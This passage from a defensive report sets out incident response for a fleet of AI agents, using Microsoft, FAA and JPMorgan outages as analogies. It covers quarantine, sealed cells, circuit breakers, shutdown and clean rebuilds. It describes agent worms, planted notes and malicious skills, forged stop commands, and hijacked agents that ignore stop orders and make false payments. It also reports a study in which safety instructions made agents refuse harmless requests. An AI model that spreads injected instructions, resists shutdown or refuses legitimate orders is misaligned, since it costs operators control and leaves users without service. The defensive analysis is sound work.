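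Microsoft's technical explanation also changed. On 13 November it blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade and a recent network change (ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026)). Three days later it listed the July defect, extra traffic from Teams and the loss of nearly 14% of server capacity to an unrelated problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

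The FAA had still not found the root cause on 15 November, and the router's manufacturer insisted that its devices "did not fail" (IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*). On 30 November the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The next day the head of the FAA told Congress, "We had a bad installation", and mentioned an undetected fibre-optic defect (Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026)). JPMorgan blamed a software bug on the first day of its outage, and Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports an FBI official's statement that it came from a software release that morning.

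The early denials of a cyberattack have held up so far, but the early explanations of what went wrong were incomplete or disputed. Although none of these cases was an attack on an agent fleet, a fleet operator would face the same uncertainty with less public scrutiny to help resolve it.

Containment can start before anyone knows the cause. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris stabilised the FAA's network by blocking the two sites that were flooding it, when the investigation had barely begun. In the invoice fleet, holding payments and saving logs make sense whether the cause is an attack or a fault. Restarting agents and reassigning their documents do not, because they can erase evidence and spread an attack.

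### What quarantine costs

Quarantine cuts a suspected agent off from work, credentials and other agents. Suppose the invoice company quarantines 250 of its 1,000 agents. The other 750 can do 750 × 1.25 = 937.5 units of work, so the company has to drop or postpone at least 62.5. If it moves all 1,000 units to them, the overload may bring down the rest of the fleet as well. In general, the share of work that has to wait when a fraction f of agents is in quarantine is

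1 − (1 − f)(1 + α)

or nothing if this is negative.

Postponing work is usually better than dropping it. Microsoft lost no email in its outage because it queued the messages and delivered them later, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). If one unit is a day's work and the quarantine lasts four days, the invoice company accumulates 250 units of late work. Once all the agents are back, their spare capacity can clear the backlog in a day.

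False alarms use up capacity too. Suppose an attacker controls 50 agents in a fleet of 1,000, and the fleet can keep working with up to 200 agents in quarantine. If a detector flags 80% of the compromised agents and 5% of the healthy ones, the operator quarantines about 40 compromised and 48 healthy agents, which is well within the limit. If the detector flags 20% of the healthy agents instead, the total rises to 230, which exceeds the limit. An attacker could therefore do damage just by making healthy agents look suspicious.

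### Teaching agents to distrust messages

An operator can also try to limit the spread by making agents more suspicious of one another, but an early experiment showed that this could make them worse at their jobs. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion. They tested safety instructions and "memory vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious request safely. In the passive versions the agent only refused or was wary, and in the active ones it also worked against the spread.

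A separate test measured cooperation by how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
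| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

On average, instructions made the agents somewhat safer but much less cooperative, while vaccines did not reduce measured cooperation. The effects varied widely between models. With GPT-3.5, instructions made explosions more common, and with one version of GPT-4o, active instructions cut acceptance from 91.7% to 16.7%.

These models are now several generations old, and accepting unusual requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. If one request in ten is unusual, passive instructions would raise refusals from about 1.3% to only 4.8% of all requests. But during an incident, many legitimate orders are unusual, such as an order to hold every payment, so a sudden warning to trust nobody could hinder the response.

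Defences outside the model avoid this trade-off. The sandbox that stopped AgentWorm in every trial works even if agents aren't suspicious, but it prevents lasting changes to their configuration. The claim filter tested by Xie and colleagues takes extra computing and time. Neither test measured agents' willingness to accept unusual requests, so the results don't show how much the trade-off has improved since 2025.

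### Sealed cells or a shared pool

An operator who separates the fleet in advance has less to decide during an attack. The table shows how many of the usual 1,000 units of work the fleet can still do as 20 sealed cells of 50 agents and as one pool that shares all its capacity.

| Event | 20 sealed cells | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| One whole group of 50 fails | 950 | 1,000 |
| 250 agents fail, all in five groups | 750 | 937.5 |
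| 250 agents fail, spread evenly | 937.5 | 937.5 |
| A worm disables every agent it can reach from one group | 950 | 0 |

When five cells fail, the other 15 have 187.5 units of spare capacity that they can't lend, because the isolation that stops the worm also prevents sharing. If an attack starts in one group, sealed cells always lose 50 units, while the pool loses 1,000 if the attack spreads and nothing if it doesn't. Cells therefore lose less capacity on average if the chance of spread is above 5%, assuming that both kinds of failure last equally long. A worm would take longer to clean up, which favours cells even more.

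The company could also let a healthy cell take on some of a failed cell's work under strict conditions. The healthy cell might use up to half its spare capacity for new invoices that the failed cell had never opened, but accept none of the failed cell's memory or unfinished tasks. This connection between cells is itself a risk if it opens automatically.

ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft had two independent gateway systems so that services could move from one to the other. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved to the gateway that also served email. When servers there began to fail, the system sent their requests to the remaining ones, and over 80% stopped responding in less than two hours. Partitions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them. Windows Central reports that Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones, partitioned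 gateway capacity and a different response to failures for Teams traffic. A fleet operator should test its partitions by deliberately overloading one, because untested partitions may not contain a real failure.

### Circuit breakers and shutdown

A circuit breaker is a program that blocks one kind of action when errors or suspicious events exceed a limit. A partial shutdown stops one cell, or every agent that has a certain skill. These options differ in speed and in what an attacker could gain by triggering them.

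| Measure | Typical speed | Damage if unnecessary | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Seconds | One function stops, such as payments to new accounts | Trip it with fake errors, without any stop command |
| Partial shutdown | Minutes, if a person decides | A cell's work stops | Disable healthy agents with a forged command, so that work moves elsewhere |
| Full shutdown | Minutes, or seconds if automatic | All 1,000 agents stop | Halt the whole company's payments with one forged command |

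Speed matters most when the attacker already controls much of the fleet. If all 1,000 agents are compromised and each is allowed to pay out $1,000 an hour, stopping them after ten seconds limits the loss to about $2,800, while stopping them after half an hour limits it to $500,000. An unnecessary hour-long pause does little harm when most invoices aren't due for weeks. The company can therefore stop payments on weak evidence, but a hospital whose agents schedule urgent treatment would need stronger evidence before stopping them.

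Once the operator knows which function is causing trouble, disabling only that function may be enough. The FAA turned off one broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. A fleet operator could likewise disable a suspect skill on all its agents and leave them working on other tasks.

Signed commands protect against outsiders who forge a stop order, but not against someone who has stolen an administrator's key. Requiring two people to approve every stop would help, but it would delay the stop. A reasonable compromise is to let any one administrator pause payments for 15 minutes and require two people for a longer stop or a restart. The system should also limit repeated pauses, or someone with one stolen key could keep the fleet idle all day.

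The operator has to stop a compromised fleet from outside the agents, for instance by blocking their transactions at the payment system, because a hijacked agent may ignore an order to stop. As in a failover, the operator also needs a list of unconfirmed payments.

### Saving evidence and revoking credentials

Responders should first disconnect a suspected agent from the network, but keep it running until they have copied its working memory, files and messages. Restarting the agent would erase its working memory, and rerunning the task can't reliably recreate it because the model may answer differently. OpenAI lost evidence of this kind when it rebuilt a service before the Hugging Face breach.

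Operators should keep logs where agents can't change them and investigators can reach them without a supplier's help. After the FAA outage, the Transportation Secretary accused L3Harris of withholding network logs, but the company said officials had had access since 14 November. Investigators who use an AI agent to read the saved messages should give it no credentials, because those messages may contain the instructions that hijacked the first agent.

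After isolating the machine, the operator should revoke every credential the agent could read, including any that other agents sent it in messages. Revoking them earlier could prompt malware such as the Mini Shai-Hulud worm to erase files. The operator should issue replacements only to rebuilt agents, because an attacker who controls an agent also gets any new key it receives.

### Choosing a clean copy

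Tampering survives a restart, so the operator needs a clean rebuild, which replaces the agents' files with versions from before the compromise. The compromise may have begun long before the first visible damage.

Suppose the company notices a false payment on 20 November. Its logs show that the agent installed a malicious skill on 28 October and saved a planted note on 3 November, and that the first false payment happened on 12 November. A copy of the agent from 11 November predates every false payment but contains both the skill and the note, so the company needs a copy from 27 October or earlier. If the logs leave the date of the first compromise uncertain, the company should assume the earliest plausible date and restore a copy from before it.

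Microsoft's defect had been in place for more than three months when it caused the outage, and the company's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that old. Engineers instead wrote an update that restored one part of the code to an earlier state. A company that keeps only 30 daily copies would find such a defect in all of them, so it should also keep some monthly copies.

Different parts of the fleet need different treatment:

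| Part | What to restore |
|---|---|
| Model, software and skills | Verified versions from before the compromise, plus later security fixes |
| Configuration | The company's template, after comparison with a record from before the compromise |
| Memory and shared documents | Entries from before the compromise; later ones only after a check against the original sources |
| Payment record | The current record, corrected against the bank's |
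| Credentials | New ones, issued after the rebuild |

All shared stores have to be clean before any agent reconnects. If the planted text is still in the template that all 1,000 agents load, even perfectly rebuilt agents will be compromised again at their next session. Replacing agents one at a time in the live fleet is also risky, because the infected agents can reinfect the clean ones. It is safer to build a separate fleet with its own channels and stores and never connect the old agents to it.

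### Testing and readmitting agents

This precaution can be slow. Suppose the company shuts down the old fleet and can rebuild 100 agents a day. The new fleet can do 125 units of work on the first day and reaches the normal 1,000 on the eighth. By then 3,500 units are waiting, and the company won't catch up until the 23rd day. It could shorten the delay by preparing clean images in advance, or by proving that some cells were never exposed and keeping them running.

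Reid and colleagues recommend testing multi-agent systems in stages that gradually increase their exposure to possible harm, and operators can readmit rebuilt agents the same way. The agents might first process test invoices, including a harmless imitation of the attack, without real credentials. They could then handle genuine invoices while a person approves each payment, and later return to their normal limits. As in a staged update, a compromise that activates only on a later trigger could still go undetected.

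Returning agents also need protection from the backlog. In Microsoft's outage, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back, and they stopped responding again. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), engineers then disconnected servers in batches, applied the fix and restarted them before reconnecting them. ABP Live reports that the stability checks at each stage lengthened the recovery. In the invoice fleet, the orchestrators should give a returning agent at most 1.25 units of work and keep the rest in the queue, with the most urgent invoices first.

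### Official guidance on agent incidents

Official advice covers the general order of these steps better than the parts specific to agents. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a general guide to computer security incidents, SP 800-61. In an abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services summarises the guide's traditional phases as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident work. He says each phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

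The definition of an incident is in dispute. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that SP 800-61 and the US federal information security law don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). For example, an invoice agent that misreads an email and pays the wrong supplier has acted within its permissions. If the company's response plan starts only when someone gains unauthorised access, nobody may be responsible for stopping that agent.

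In undated slides, NIST asks whether the existing guidance is sufficient and proposes two workstreams. The first would update incident response for attacks on AI. NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. Digital Health Insights notes that these controls assume a company already has incident response, so they wouldn't fill the gap.

In May 2026, CISA and its partners published non-binding guidance advising organisations to expect unexpected behaviour from agents and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in TinyFish, 2026). For the invoice company, that principle supports keeping spare capacity and sealed cells, but it doesn't set a number for either.

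Industry has started to write more detailed procedures. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks for poisoned training data and for prompt injection through several channels. A company that adopts a playbook still has to decide who may stop the fleet, how much work it can postpone and how far back its clean copies must go.
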